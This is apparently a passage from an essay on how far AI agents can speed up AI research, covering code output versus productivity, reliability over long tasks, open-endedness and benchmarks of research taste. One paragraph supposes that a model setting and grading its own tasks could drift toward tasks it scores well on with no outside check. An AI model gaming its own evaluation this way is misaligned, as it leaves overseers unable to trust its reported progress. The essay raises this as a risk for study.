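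Researchers' productivity can rise much less than their output of code. Anthropic reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Thomas Kwa of METR argues in the organisation's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise in merged code implies that coding agents have made individual researchers more than twice as productive. A one-time doubling would raise the pace of progress only once. For progress to keep accelerating, each better model would have to raise researchers' productivity again by enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

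### Small gains in score can bring large benefits

Even if gains in score keep shrinking, the benefits may not. A proof with one gap doesn't establish its result, so the step that closes the gap may be worth more than all the earlier ones. Similarly, a small change can make a battery design usable if it was running two degrees too hot.

A large gain in one part of the work can also look small in an average. In *EdgeBench*'s gravitational-wave task, GPT-5.5 spent its final hours on the signal from one of the two detectors and raised that part of the score from about 47 to 95. The overall score rose by only about seven points because this part counted for 15% of the total. Someone who needed that signal would have found those hours the most useful of the run.

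Small gains in reliability at each step can make an agent much more likely to finish a long job. If an agent has to complete 100 steps in a row and has a 99% chance of succeeding at each, it finishes the whole job 37% of the time. At 99.5% it finishes 61% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 90% of the time.

This matters for AI research because people can run thousands of copies of an agent that finishes a job without help, but they need to check the work of one that fails two times out of three. A small late gain could therefore cause a large jump in research effort. Many small gains have no such effect. For example, Whitfill and Wu mention that AlphaEvolve found algorithms that cut a language model's training time by 1%. This can save a lot of money on an expensive training run, but it speeds up the next round of research by at most 1%.

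### New tasks, and who decides which ones matter

Researchers who study open-endedness ask how a system can keep producing new things, as biological evolution and human culture do, rather than how long it can keep improving one thing. Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2024 that this ability is essential for superhuman AI. They call a system open-ended if an observer finds its products both novel and learnable. The products are novel if the observer keeps failing to predict what comes next, and learnable if studying earlier products makes later ones easier to predict. Random noise is always unpredictable, but it isn't learnable because studying it doesn't help the observer predict what follows. A loop that spends its last 400 iterations adjusting the same few settings isn't open-ended either, because its products soon stop being novel.

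On this view, the decline within a run is expected, and the remedy is to change the task. The two decay laws give this some support, because under them a fixed number of iterations yields far more when spread over many tasks than when used on one. If a system could keep finding new tasks as valuable as the old ones, its total progress would grow in proportion to its work, even though gains on each task still followed the same declining curve.

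The condition about value is hard to meet. A computer can generate endless new tasks, such as sorting ever longer lists of numbers, but nearly all of them are worthless, so someone has to judge which ones matter. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed benchmarks quickly go out of date and that human evaluation can't keep up as systems grow. They propose that models take over the evaluation too. But a model that sets its own tasks and marks its own work could drift towards tasks on which it scores well, and there would be no outside score to reveal the problem.

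Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, studies when an agent that learns from a teacher's answers can safely do without the teacher. With the right finite set of test questions, the agent can learn a solution and know that it is correct everywhere. But Lu proves that no general procedure can find such a set for every possible family of programs, even when there are only two candidates. This is a limited warning because the result concerns guarantees and, as Lu points out, puts no limit on how fast agents can improve in practice.

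*TastyBench*, a project to measure how well models judge research, separates strategic taste, which is choosing what problem to work on, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. Researchers with good taste also learn more from the same limited computing power because they pick the right experiments.

Models still judge research proposals less well than experienced researchers do, at least in AI safety. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two research proposals was better, for 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong views. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Guessing would give 50%, and 92 pairs are barely enough to distinguish 60% from that. The researchers' preferences may also be wrong, since nobody carried out the proposals to compare their results.

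If people remain better at choosing problems, their judgement could become a bottleneck in the same way as chips. AI researchers might exhaust each new problem in days and then wait for a person to find another worth solving.
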